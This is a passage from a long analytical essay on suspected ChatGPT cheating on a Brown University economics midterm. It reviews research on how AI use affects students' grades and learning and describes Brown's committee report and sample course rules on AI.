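The claim that cheating at university leads to a failing society also needs evidence. Serrano is right to worry if people who cheat on exams go on to falsify accounts or test results. But if most of them cheat only when a course seems pointless or nobody is watching, better exams would solve much of the problem. His argument about his own profession is stronger. In both June interviews, he asked what credibility academics will have if "we no longer defend truth and decency and honesty." A university that certifies what students know has to care whether the certificate is true, whatever the effect on society.

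### Who is to blame

The biologist PZ Myers argued on Pharyngula that Serrano should have expected the drop in scores. Myers had suspected his own students of cheating in online exams but hadn't punished them. "I couldn't blame them for taking advantage of the system," he wrote. Jerry Coyne, another biologist, replied on Why Evolution Is True that this amounts to telling students they may cheat if they can get away with it.

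Myers is right about what to expect. Serrano made much the same point when he told Gioino that with take-home exams it is "too easy for students to succumb to temptation". But an incentive doesn't remove responsibility. All 86 students had the same opportunity, and at least a few seem to have resisted it. The students had also signed a pledge, and those who broke it gained at the expense of classmates as well as "the system". Coyne's argument about blame is stronger, although he and Myers hardly differ about the remedy. Coyne wants to end take-home exams and keep phones and laptops out of the exam room.

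Other readers thought that students might not see using AI as cheating. One commenter on Coyne's blog asked whether a take-home exam allows notes, a textbook, a calculator or a Google search, which now returns an AI answer. Another argued that professors first have to convince students that their definition of cheating is reasonable. These are good points about many courses, but they do little to excuse students in this one because the midterm was closed-book. Even a student who thought of ChatGPT as just another reference knew that references were forbidden.

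The choice of exam is harder to defend. ChatGPT had been available for more than three years by March 2026, but Serrano's graders pasted the questions into it only after the exam, when they saw that it could answer them. Had they done this before, Serrano would have known that he was relying entirely on trust. His plan to use the extra time for harder questions made matters worse, because students gain more from help on a harder exam.

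Friedman would keep take-home exams, but only where they don't count toward a grade. Students can also use tests to find out what they haven't understood, and professors can use them to find out what to teach again. He finds this especially useful in economics, where students think they already know what words like "competition" and "efficient" mean. Nobody has a reason to cheat on an ungraded test. But ungraded exams wouldn't have solved Serrano's problem in the spring of 2026, because he still needed a fair way to grade students who were afraid of classrooms.

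The case changed how some educators talked about the problem. In a short July 8 post, *Suspecting AI cheating, Ivy League prof ordered an in-person final*, Spencer Greenhalgh (2026) writes that he has always resisted "demonizing students" and prefers to adapt assessments rather than police people, but he calls what happened at Brown "untenable". By the fall, some critics were looking beyond students. Pomerantz (2026), in *Colleges Created the AI Cheating Problem*, argues that universities can't solve AI cheating without confronting the incentives and institutional cultures that encourage it. Kumar blames students for "torching higher ed", instructors for letting it burn, and administrators for adding fuel.

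Kumar also recounts that a student who works with him saw "a sea of students" using ChatGPT on their phones during an in-class assessment in a large lecture hall. That course also gave take-home exams. Moving exams into the classroom, the usual remedy, evidently achieves little if nobody supervises them.

### Pressure, grading curves and panic

Two Brown employees gave the most sympathetic explanation of cheating. Love Wallace, the dean who screens academic code cases, told The Brown Daily Herald that students almost never break the code out of malice, and described "a split second decision" under immense pressure. Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics, said that students in such cases usually haven't studied and are "panicking like crazy".

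Wallace and Kuo were talking about cheating in general, and their description doesn't fit Serrano's midterm very well. Students had practically unlimited time, so they could calm down, try again or stop for the night. Copying several proofs from a chatbot also takes more than a split second. Students could still panic in the last hours before a deadline, especially if they had started too late.

Liam Fitzgerald, a business economics student, gave the newspaper an explanation that fits better. He said that people cheat because they have a lot going on and don't believe they can learn the material in time. If the take-home format drew students into a course that was too hard for them, many would have been in that position by March, and extra hours for the exam would not have made up for the weeks of study they still needed.

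Irene Zheng, who studies applied mathematics and economics, blamed grading curves. If a curve gives fewer than half of the class an A, and half of the class cheats and scores 98 or more, an honest student with a 92 can't get an A. Students who only suspect their classmates of cheating then have a reason to cheat too. Laurent Lessard of Northeastern University told Svrluga that competition for jobs and admissions has a similar effect, because students know that their rivals are using AI.

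Genie Dickens, a student of biology and economics, pointed to practice exams, which let people guess what will come up and store formulas in a calculator or on a note. That may explain cheating in other economics courses, but this method would have been little use on Serrano's midterm, where he had changed the models.

The newspaper doesn't identify any of these three students as a member of Serrano's class. Gioino, Pascual and Svrluga don't quote anyone who took the midterm either, so the students at the center of the public argument are absent from it. They have good reasons to stay quiet, since a student who admitted cheating could face a complaint, and one who denied it would have trouble proving they hadn't cheated. The closest thing to student testimony in these articles is a statement in The New York Times by Theo Baker, a 2026 Stanford graduate. Pascual quotes him as saying that he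 knew nobody who hadn't used AI "to get through some assignment in college". But using AI for an assignment isn't always against the rules, and it is very different from copying on a closed-book exam.

### What Serrano would allow

Serrano told Gioino that he was sure AI had "appropriate uses" in education and could be very useful to students and help them learn, as long as universities were clear about the risk to academic integrity. So he objects to AI that replaces a student's thinking. His criticism of button-pressers wouldn't apply to a student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes a new one alone.

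He also sounded more hopeful in July than he did in the headlines. He told Svrluga the "happy news" was that one very strong group had shown on the final that they knew the difficult material well. The average was 48.6, so that group can't have been large, but he wasn't writing off the whole class. "With enough people thinking, we should all figure out better solutions," he said.

By November his advice had become more specific. He told The Korea Daily that professors should give at least one supervised exam without AI, written or oral, to learn what students can do on their own. He also recommended exams that allow AI within clear limits, and mandatory ethics teaching. Professors can easily enforce these limits in a supervised room, where they can decide which programs the computers run, but at home the limits would depend on trust, as the closed-book rule did.

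His view of punishment seems to have changed too. In June he told Gioino that universities needed guardrails and, if those failed, should "be prepared to implement consequences". In November he thought it most effective to remove the immediate penalty so that students would confess. He explained that punishment works against a few isolated cheaters, but that it is nearly impossible to prove a case against more than half of a large class.

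## Larger studies of AI cheating and learning

Like Serrano, researchers who study how common AI cheating is mostly depend on students to admit it. Their surveys probably miss many cheaters, but they suggest that it is unusual for most of a class to cheat with AI on a single exam. Other researchers have tested whether students who rely on AI are less capable without it. This research is also relevant to ECON 1170, because students who had AI do their weekly exercises could have failed the final even if they took the midterm honestly.

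### What students admit in surveys

The largest survey of undergraduates' AI use appeared in the journal Science in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his coauthors analyzed answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that about two-thirds of the students used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least once a month. At least 9% of those who used AI said they had cheated with it.

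The 9% is therefore a share of AI users. If two-thirds of students used AI, about 6% of all students had cheated with it. The rate was 7% among monthly users and 26% among daily users. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more. Even at the daily users' rate, a class of 86 would have only about 22 cheaters, while Serrano suspects at least 50.

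The survey's figures are probably too low. Students may not want to admit cheating, so Chirikov's team asked about it indirectly. A common way to do this is a list experiment. A random half of the respondents sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus one about cheating with AI. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit cheating. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% of students have cheated.

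An indirect question helps only with students who know they cheated. Chirikov said rules on AI vary so much between courses that students may not recognize when they have broken one. The question's wording also matters. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University point out in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) that the researchers asked about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work. That covers a copied essay or proof, but not asking a chatbot which answer to tick on a multiple-choice test. Chan and Brownell suspect this is why only 5% of biology students reported cheating.

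Under this wording, a student who copied a proof from ChatGPT on Serrano's midterm would count as a cheater. A student who only asked ChatGPT whether each statement was true, and then wrote the proofs alone, might not count as one, even though the closed-book rule forbade both.

The answers are also old. Students gave them in spring 2024, and Chirikov himself told Kapoor that the survey feels like it is "from a past life already." Chan and Brownell note that models with better reasoning arrived in September 2024. Before then, students had less to gain from asking a chatbot for a proof.

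### Forbidden AI use at Harvard

A more recent survey found higher numbers at Harvard, a university much like Brown. The student newspaper sent a questionnaire to 1,714 seniors in May 2026, and 680 of them (40%) responded, according to *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026). In the report's academic section, 25% of respondents said they had cheated "in an academic context" by any method, and 33% said they had used AI for an assignment without the instructor's permission (Lemann and Ory, 2026).

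The 33% is the better comparison with Brown, since the other figure includes students who copied a friend's homework. Oddly, the 33% is also the larger figure, so some seniors who had used AI against the rules evidently didn't report it as cheating. If the same students answered both questions, at least 8% of them left it out, or about a quarter of those who had broken a rule on AI.

The Harvard Crimson had found that 47% of the class of 2024 and 30% of the class of 2025 said they had cheated. Admitted cheating fell by almost half in two years, while the share of seniors who used AI against the rules hardly changed. Harvard students may have given up other forms of cheating or stopped thinking of AI use as cheating.

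Of the seniors who had used AI against the rules, 93% said nobody had discovered it, and 2.6% had faced discipline. If a third of the 680 respondents broke such a rule, about six students were disciplined.

Harvard's 33% covers cheating on any assignment during college, whereas Serrano suspects 58% of his class of cheating on one exam. Part of the difference may come from the 60% of seniors who didn't respond, some of whom had more cheating to hide. Serrano's students had also enrolled in a course that promised unsupervised exams, and neither survey covered a group like that.

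Students can use AI a great deal without cheating. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that over 80% of students at another selective college had started using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Many had it do their work, but many also used it to assist them, and most believed it improved their learning.

### Grades and test scores since ChatGPT

Chirikov's next study, *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), used grade data and didn't depend on self-reports. It covered 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, for the fall semesters from 2018 to 2025. He used syllabi, which Texas requires its public universities to post online, to work out what share of each course's tasks was writing or coding just before ChatGPT came out. He then compared how grades changed in courses with more and less of this work.

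He estimates that AI raised the share of A grades by 13 percentage points in a course made up entirely of writing and coding, compared with a course that has none. In the average course, these tasks made up 24% of the total, which implies a rise of about three points. Across all the courses, the share of A grades rose by about four points, from 44% to 48%.

Chirikov tested whether grades had risen because students learned more with AI's help. He separated courses by how much of the grade came from take-home work, including unsupervised exams. Where take-home work counted for 30% or less, he found almost no effect. In the other courses, the effect was 16 points larger. If AI had taught students more, their grades should have risen on supervised exams too.

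Chirikov's study shows that grades became less informative, but not how many students cheated, because he couldn't tell which students used AI or whether their professors allowed it. It also provides little evidence about proofs, since nearly all the tasks he measured were writing. He cites an earlier study at an Israeli university that compared the same students' grades in courses with take-home and in-class assessment. AI seemed to raise the take-home grades and reduce the differences between them. Serrano's midterm was an extreme case of this, as 40 students scored exactly 100.

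*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) provides a closer parallel to Serrano's two exams. It compares two kinds of problems in ALEKS, an online math program from the publisher McGraw Hill. Students can easily paste word problems into a chatbot, but they have to solve the other kind on an interactive graph, where AI is less help. Two of the paper's authors, Eric Cosyn and Eyad Kurd-Misto, work for McGraw Hill.

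After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 2.8% every quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth-graders.

Less time could just mean more efficient study, but the test results suggest otherwise. Students used to get about 80% of word problems right on supervised placement tests, according to FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University. After ChatGPT's release this fell to about 60%, while scores on word problems rose on tests that nobody supervised. (FutureEd calls the fall a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds of a correct answer. The share of correct answers fell by a quarter, but the odds fell from 4 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which is more than 60%.)

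Scores on graph problems didn't decline, which makes it hard to blame the pandemic or weaker students in general, since both should have lowered scores on all kinds of problems. But Rismanchian and colleagues infer AI use from this pattern and don't observe it. Students who take supervised tests may also differ from those who take unsupervised ones, while Serrano could compare the same 59 people under both conditions.

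### Exam scores in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) includes the month when each student said they had started using AI, which the American studies lacked. In June 2025, the education bureau of a county in central China surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled there. Around 80% used generative AI. The bureau also supplied the students' homework scores, the time they spent on homework, and their results on monthly closed-book exams in school.

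The researchers compared students' scores before and after they started using AI, and subtracted any change over the same period among students who never used it. For example, if a student's average falls from 100 to 82 in the six months after starting, while the average of comparable nonusers rises from 100 to 102, the estimated effect is a loss of 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI, as they had before the users started. The two groups don't have to be equally good students.

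After about six months, homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Exam scores were 20% lower, so a student who would have scored 70 would get a 56 instead.

AI users also scored about 7% lower on average on both the high school and college entrance exams. The loss grew slowly, reaching 24% on the high school exam and 18% on the college exam among students who had used AI for two years or more. A gradual loss makes sense because the exams cover several years of material, including what students learned before they had AI.

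Strömberg and colleagues think most of these students had AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. They got high homework scores and very low exam scores. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes, about as long as students without AI, did about as well as those students on exams. The loss also grew with reported use, from 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

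The effect is very large. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, compares the loss in China with the gain in a well-known trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The loss was more than four times as large, relative to the usual spread of students' scores. He worries that some other event may have both pushed students toward AI and lowered their scores. For example, many Chinese parents move away for work, and their children tend to do worse in school afterwards.

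Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI saw their average fall by more than 20% in six months. Family trouble therefore can't explain the whole loss, though it could still explain part of it.

Students saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, 5 or 6% of their total study time, yet their exam scores fell by a fifth. The researchers suggest that the drop was so large because practice teaches more than the same amount of time spent listening in class, and because students who use AI for their weekend homework probably use it for other work too.

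The reported start dates are also a problem. The estimated loss after five months of use was greatest in early 2023, at around 25%. These students said they had started in September or October 2022, but ChatGPT didn't come out until November 30, and Doubao, now one of the most popular tools in the county, followed in August 2023. They either used much weaker programs or misremembered when they started, and it is hard to see how AI could have done enough of their homework by then to lower their scores that much. They were a small group, and most users started much later. For students who had used AI for five months by June 2025, the estimated loss was 16%, which is probably a better guide to how today's chatbots affect scores.

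### Experiments with students

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to use AI by assigning access at random. The best-known such experiment appears in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues that the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. The experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in fall 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

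Students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a tutor version that included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only traditional materials such as textbooks.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but did 17% worse on the test that followed. The tutor's hints prevented this harm, but students who used it did only about as well on the test as those without AI, despite solving 127% more practice problems.

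An experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont had a more positive result. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students in a randomly chosen half of the computer labs could use any AI tool and were given a ChatGPT account. All the students then took a short multiple-choice test without help.

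Students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the advantage was still 5.1 points. Students with AI had spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up.

About half of the students who used AI mainly asked it to explain things, and they kept their gains a week later. About a third had it do the work for them. AI improved their first essays, but the improvement disappeared when they had to write alone. This comparison is weaker than the main one because students chose how to use AI. Students in the AI group also broke the rules more often on the first test, even with a proctor in the room, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

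*Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is the study closest to Serrano's subject. It compared two sections of an advanced economics course over a semester. Rojas taught both and gave them the same lectures, homework and exams. He encouraged the 29 students in the afternoon section to use AI, showed them how to use it for tasks such as brainstorming and revision, and required them to disclose their use. He forbade the 28 students in the morning section to use AI as a substitute for their own work and advised them on studying without it.

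Both sections took two midterms on paper, without notes or technology, and the researchers found no detectable difference in scores. Students in the AI section reported spending less time on the course outside class, and Rojas says in UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* that AI helped them learn "more efficiently and confidently."

The study had so few students that it could easily have missed a small effect. The margin of error on the first midterm was about five or six points in either direction. The study would probably have detected a loss as large as the one in Turkey, which would be about 14 points on an exam with an average of 80. Rojas also chose which section could use AI instead of assigning it at random, and nobody could check whether the other section obeyed the ban at home. Homework scores were very high in both sections. The study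 is therefore a better test of guiding AI use versus banning it than of using AI versus not using it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who decided which students had AI | What students had | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strömberg and colleagues | The students | Ordinary chatbots | 20% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chance | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chance | Tutor that gave hints | About the same |
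| Contractor and Reyes | Chance | Ordinary chatbots, in one timed session | 6.7 points higher |
| Rojas and colleagues | The instructor | Ordinary chatbots, with guidance | No detectable difference |

The Turkish experiment shows that the losses can't be explained entirely by differences between students who choose to use AI and those who don't. Researchers there assigned the ordinary chatbot at random, and the loss was nearly as large as in China. It was also immediate, while in China it took about six months to develop. Strömberg and colleagues think this is because the Turkish chatbot already had the homework questions programmed in, whereas the Chinese students had to find out how to get answers from general-purpose tools.

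How students used AI explains more. Students learn to solve math problems mostly by solving them, so a student who gets the answer from a chatbot skips the practice. At Middlebury, students had to understand a new topic, and AI did some of the writing, which left them more time to read. They also had little reason to rush, because they had to stay in the lab for most of an hour. Students working at home can finish early and do something else, and the time records from China and from ALEKS suggest that many do.

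The tests also differed. The few multiple-choice questions about carbon capture mostly required people to remember and understand what they had read, while students in Turkey had to solve problems themselves. ECON 1170 is much closer to the Turkish case because students have to find the steps of a proof on their own.

Guidance seems to help, but it is less clear that it makes students learn more than they would without AI. Neither the tutor in Turkey nor the advice at UMass Amherst changed exam scores much. Strömberg and colleagues mention one better result: students in a Harvard physics course learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active learning class. But they also note that free tutoring tools already exist in China, where most students choose chatbots that give them the answer.

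In a widely read 2025 paper, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined earlier studies and concluded that ChatGPT had a positive effect on learning. The journal has since retracted the paper, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. Strömberg and colleagues cite it as background, but none of their own results depend on it.

### Homework and the ECON 1170 final

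The suspected rate of cheating in Serrano's class is well above the rates students admit to in the surveys, but the gap between supervised and unsupervised work is common. Similar gaps appeared with word problems on ALEKS and between homework and exams in China.

These studies also suggest a second way AI could have lowered scores on the final. ECON 1170 had weekly exercises, and other economics professors at Brown had seen students turn in perfect homework and then do poorly on tests. If Serrano's students also gave their exercises to a chatbot, they would have missed most of the practice they needed to write proofs under supervision in May.

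The effect could have been large. The weakest earlier class averaged 65 on the final. If a class of the same ability lost 20% of its score, as the Chinese students did, it would average 52, or 54 with the 17% loss found in Turkey. Both are close to the actual average of 48.6. These comparisons are rough because the other studies tested schoolchildren, mostly on easier material, and the Chinese losses took about six months to develop, longer than a semester at Brown. Serrano's students also had several weeks' warning of the supervised final, so some probably started doing the exercises themselves.

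This makes the scores on the final easier to explain without assuming that the class was weak or the exam unusually hard. It doesn't make it more likely that students took the midterm honestly, because those who had used AI to do their exercises since January would have been worse at proofs by March 5 and would have needed even more help to average 96.

For individual students, though, it matters whether they used AI on the midterm or only on the exercises. A student could have written the midterm alone, started using AI for the exercises later in the semester, and done badly on the final. Those scores would look like the scores of someone who cheated on the midterm. Serrano could look for signs of AI use in the exercise grades, if he still has them. In China, among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest homework scores tended to do worst on exams. If the same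 was true of the 59 students who took the final, AI had probably been doing their homework as well.

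## Brown's AI report and new course rules

Serrano has stopped giving take-home exams and no longer counts homework toward the grade. In July 2026 a Brown committee published a long report on AI in teaching, and in August it gave professors sample AI rules for their syllabi. Brown planned to spend the fall discussing whether it also needs a default rule for every course.

### How economists changed their courses

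By April, Serrano had decided to return to in-person exams in all his courses, The Brown Daily Herald reported. In July he said take-home exams, "at least as we understood them", were a thing of the past, according to the Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks*. He had also stopped counting homework toward the final grade because students were using AI for it.

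Bobby Pakzad-Hurson made a smaller change, lowering the weight of homework but keeping it in the grade, after seeing perfect homework from students who then did poorly on tests. He doesn't plan to give take-home exams in the foreseeable future.

The weight given to homework can decide whether a student passes. Suppose a student has a chatbot do the homework and gets 100 on it, but averages 40 on supervised exams. The student's final grade is 52 if homework counts for 20%, 43 if it counts for 5%, and 40 if it counts for nothing. A student who averages 75 on both gets 75 with any of these weights.

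Removing the reward for copying doesn't make students practice, though. Sylvia Kuo grades homework on effort, so her students gain little from polished answers, but she still saw signs of AI in their work. Her exam scores have also fallen in the past year, although the content has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She thinks students aren't using their "own brain" to learn. The newspaper gives no figures, and scores could have fallen for other reasons, such as the shooting. But the decline fits the studies in which students who let AI do their homework did worse on exams.

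Serrano's students may also skip exercises that don't count. But they will know from the first day that supervised exams determine their grade, whereas the spring 2026 class found out only after the midterm.

### A committee older than the case

Brown released its report on July 7, nine days after El País made the case international news. The timing made the report easy to mistake for a response to Serrano. Jerry Coyne wrote on the website Why Evolution Is True, "Now Brown is adjusting its rules," and said the changes would make things easier for students.

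Brown's provost, Francis J. Doyle III, appointed the Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee in March 2025, a year before the midterm. The committee delivered a full draft in February 2026 and presented it to deans, department chairs and professors that spring. It revised the draft after hearing from colleagues, so the case could have influenced the wording of the final version, Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), but the findings and recommendations don't mention the case.

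Doyle had told the committee that the "key question" was how Brown could best use generative AI in teaching, not whether it should. That made a recommendation to ban AI unlikely from the start. The committee had 13 faculty and staff members and no students, although it later adopted "partner with students" as one of its principles.

### What the committee learned

To find out what people at Brown thought, the committee put out a feedback form for three weeks in October 2025. It didn't run a proper survey, because university policy requires six months of planning for any survey that includes students. The form drew 697 responses, from 147 undergraduates, 276 graduate and medical students, 105 faculty members and 169 other staff. (The committee also gives the total as 693, but the four groups add up to 697.)

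The committee warned that the respondents were not a representative sample, and that people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to Brown as a whole.

Among the undergraduates who responded, 56% used generative AI daily or weekly. The most common academic use was having it explain solutions to difficult homework, which 42% reported. Only 4% said they had used it to write first drafts, and 30% had not used it for learning or coursework at all. These figures are weak evidence about cheating, since having AI explain a solution may be allowed and students who break rules have a reason not to mention it. To estimate cheating, the committee used recent surveys in the United States and Britain, in which a quarter of students said they had submitted assignments completed by AI.

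Three-quarters of the responding faculty and 74% of the undergraduates were concerned about students cheating. Even more, 95% of the faculty and 88% of the undergraduates, thought AI might reduce what students learn in the long term. The committee found that students who rarely or never used AI were more likely to have each concern, though 78% of the undergraduates who used it every day were also worried about their long-term learning. One commenter on Why Evolution Is True took the report to show the opposite, that the heaviest users worry the most, and concluded that schools and colleges should ban AI for students.

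The review of course syllabi is better evidence because it didn't depend on who chose to respond. Three master's students examined almost 3,000 syllabi from two academic years. They sorted the AI policies with a local copy of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, so that the documents never left Brown.

| AI policy in the syllabus | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 66% |
| No AI use | 9% | 14% |
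| Some AI use | 11% | 19% |
| AI integrated into the course | 2% | 1% |

AI worked less well for the committee when members had Google's Gemini summarize the policies of 12 other universities. Gemini did not distinguish official rules from teaching centers' advice, so members had to go back over the examples, and they estimated that it saved them only a modest amount of time.

The syllabi also show that the feedback form could be misleading. Of the faculty who responded, 81% said they had an AI policy, and 94% of those said they put it in the syllabus. So about 76% of respondents reported having a policy in the syllabus, more than twice the 34% the students had found for the previous year. Some professors had probably added a policy since then, but those who already had one were also more likely to fill in a form about AI.

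Brown had no general rule on AI use, so students did not know what was allowed when a syllabus had no policy. In December 2024, Doyle said that AI use in the classroom was "at the discretion of the instructors", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After appointing provost, more AI initiatives are coming to Brown* (2024). Nick Burleson, a computer engineering student, told the newspaper in July, "Nobody has a clue of what to do and everybody has different opinions."

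Clearer syllabi help students who want to follow the rules but don't know them. They would have made little difference to Serrano's midterm, where the closed-book rule was already clear.

### Advice on exams and detection software

In its report, Brown University's committee discusses several ways to redesign exams and assignments, including asking for more than a chatbot can do. It cites a 2024 book by José Bowen and C. Edward Watson, who argued that chatbots can routinely produce "C"-level work, so professors should raise their expectations. The "C"-level estimate was already out of date when Brown published the report. By early 2026, the best models could write correct proofs for most of the problems in *QEDBENCH*, many of which are at graduate level. Most of Serrano's students would have failed an exam that was too hard for those models.

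Another approach is to test basic knowledge in person, through oral exams or "blue books", the paper booklets American students traditionally use for exams. The committee warns that some important work, such as solving a large problem or revising an argument, doesn't fit into even a multi-hour exam. Serrano had valued the take-home format for a similar reason, but he has given it up to get scores he can trust.

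For longer work, the committee suggests dividing it into stages and having students do the key ones in class, where the professor can watch their ideas develop and give feedback. A class could work through a hard proof this way over several sessions. This would take up lecture time, and students could still ask a chatbot for ideas between sessions, but they would have to understand those ideas well enough to continue the proof in class without it.

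The committee also recommends "authentic" assessment, meaning tasks that resemble work outside the university, often with AI allowed. These tasks address the complaint that students can't use AI in exams even though they will have it at work, but they don't measure what students can do on their own, which Serrano needed to know.

The committee is skeptical of detection software. Detectors flag human writing, miss AI writing and are biased against people who aren't native English speakers. They also can't distinguish AI grammar corrections from a draft written entirely by AI, a serious flaw in a course that allows only the corrections. Seven of the 13 universities in the committee's comparison discouraged detectors or declined to endorse them, and none of the 13 endorsed them. Some students now deliberately add errors to their writing because they fear being accused of using AI.

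The committee therefore wants Brown to teach professors why they shouldn't base an academic code case entirely on AI detection. This advice wouldn't rule out evidence like Serrano's, which came from comparing exams with ChatGPT's answers and with each other.

### "De-emphasize punishment"

The last of the committee's ten principles is to "de-emphasize punishment". The committee asks Brown to avoid "highly restrictive and punitive rules" about AI. It addressed this advice to the university, though Inside Higher Ed presented it as advice to professors. The committee gives three reasons: nobody can check with complete accuracy whether a student used AI, norms will probably change in the coming years, and people will talk more openly about AI if the conversation isn't about punishment. Elsewhere in the report, the committee cites research by Irene Hou and colleagues that links punitive or unclear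 policies to secrecy and shame among students.

On Why Evolution Is True, Coyne called this "softness on cheaters". He suspected the committee saw students as victims, or as customers whose high tuition buys them good grades. He has no evidence for either motive, and the committee's reasons don't depend on them. He also said the softness included relaxing bans on AI. The phrase "highly restrictive" partly supports this claim, but the committee's proposals would still let a professor forbid AI completely, overriding any university default. The committee also wants Brown to enforce "bright lines around misuse".

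Coyne's objection is stronger against the committee's first reason. Brown doesn't need certainty to find a student responsible, because its standard is "more likely than not", and it can rarely be certain about other kinds of cheating either. Doubt about who used AI is a good reason to look for better evidence, but not to give a student a lighter penalty after a fair hearing. The committee doesn't explain what should happen to students who cross one of its bright lines.

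Economists also tend to argue that penalties should be higher when offenders are hard to catch. Suppose cheating is worth 10 points to a student, and professors catch one cheater in 20. The penalty would have to exceed 200 points to outweigh the gain on average, which is far more than a zero on one exam. But a penalty that severe would also greatly harm anyone a panel wrongly found responsible. Supervised exams deter cheating better because they make it harder to do and easier to catch. The committee's advice to change how professors test students is therefore more useful against cheating than its advice about punishment.

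Serrano's approach was close to the committee's, since he had told students he wouldn't fail them for cheating. He spoke fairly well of the report, telling The Brown Daily Herald that the committee had "done a decent job putting together a set of guidelines" and that AI had to be "properly understood and properly incorporated into our curriculum". He objected to how administrators had responded to his case, but he doesn't seem to have blamed the committee for it.

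### A default rule based on human help

The committee's first recommendation is that Brown publish baseline rules for AI, based on the help students may already accept from other people. Students could have a chatbot quiz them on the material or point out confusing passages in a term paper, as a classmate or roommate may do now. They could not have it outline a required paper or solve a problem on a take-home exam, because they may not get an outline from a professor at another school or pay a service for the solution.

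Departments could set different rules for their subjects, and professors could do the same for their courses or individual assignments. The Academic Code Committee would consider all these written rules when judging a complaint.

Comparing AI with human help is a reasonable way to judge whether using it is honest, but a poor way to judge whether it helps students learn. Serrano's midterm would be an easy case, since it is almost the committee's own example. The weekly exercises are harder to judge. If students may ask a classmate to explain a difficult solution, they could ask ChatGPT too. But a chatbot, unlike a classmate, will explain every exercise at any hour, and a student who always reads the explanation first gets little more practice than one who copies.

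Written rules may also correct a long-held view of what counts as cheating. The committee cites studies from 2002 to 2010 in which 95% of undergraduates considered using an electronic device during an exam serious or moderate cheating, but only 60% said the same of pasting text from sources such as the internet. It infers that many students have long doubted that using technology outside a supervised room "really" counts. A take-home exam is an unsupervised exam, so it falls between these cases, and some of Serrano's students may have seen using ChatGPT on it as a minor offense.

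The committee also recommends updating Brown's academic codes for undergraduates and graduate students. It leaves hard questions open, such as whether a text is still in a student's "own words" after AI has improved the grammar, or whether ideas are still the student's own after brainstorming with a chatbot. In a letter to the campus, Brown University's *GAITL Report and Next Steps for GenAI* (2026), Doyle described updating the codes as a medium-term step that would begin with a formal governance process. His office was still drawing up a plan for it in July.

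### The second committee and its sample rules

That summer Doyle convened an expanded committee, GAITL Phase 2, to work on the baseline. The committee was to write sample course policies by August 18, ranging from "no AI" to full integration, and then consult faculty, staff and students in the fall (Brown University, 2026). Love Wallace, the dean who screened academic code cases, was a member through July, according to Brown University's announcement.

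The first committee had advised Brown to publish baseline rules, but the second had the more cautious charge of helping to find out "if, and how" Brown should have a default policy. In an August interview with Brown University, committee co-chair Michael Littman said it was "really hard" to have one campus-wide policy on which AI uses suit which classes, and Doyle stressed that professors have "full agency" over their own rules. Neither remark rules out a baseline that professors could override, but the administration was clearly in no hurry to impose one.

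Along with the sample policies, the committee released a web tool called the AI Policy Explorer. Professors tick the uses of AI they want to forbid or allow, and the tool assembles a draft policy for them to edit. Brown University's *Example AI Policy Statements* (2026) explains how the committee made the tool. Gemini generated 114 learning outcomes for courses in different fields, then 15 uses of AI that could prevent students from reaching them or professors from assessing them. The committee added three more prohibitions, including a ban on all AI. Gemini also drafted the list of 19 uses that professors might allow.

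The committee strongly encourages professors to explain the reasons for their rules. In a course like ECON 1170, a professor could point out that students who let a chatbot write their proofs won't be able to write one on the final. That gives students a selfish reason to follow the rule at home, where nobody can enforce it, but only if the final is supervised.

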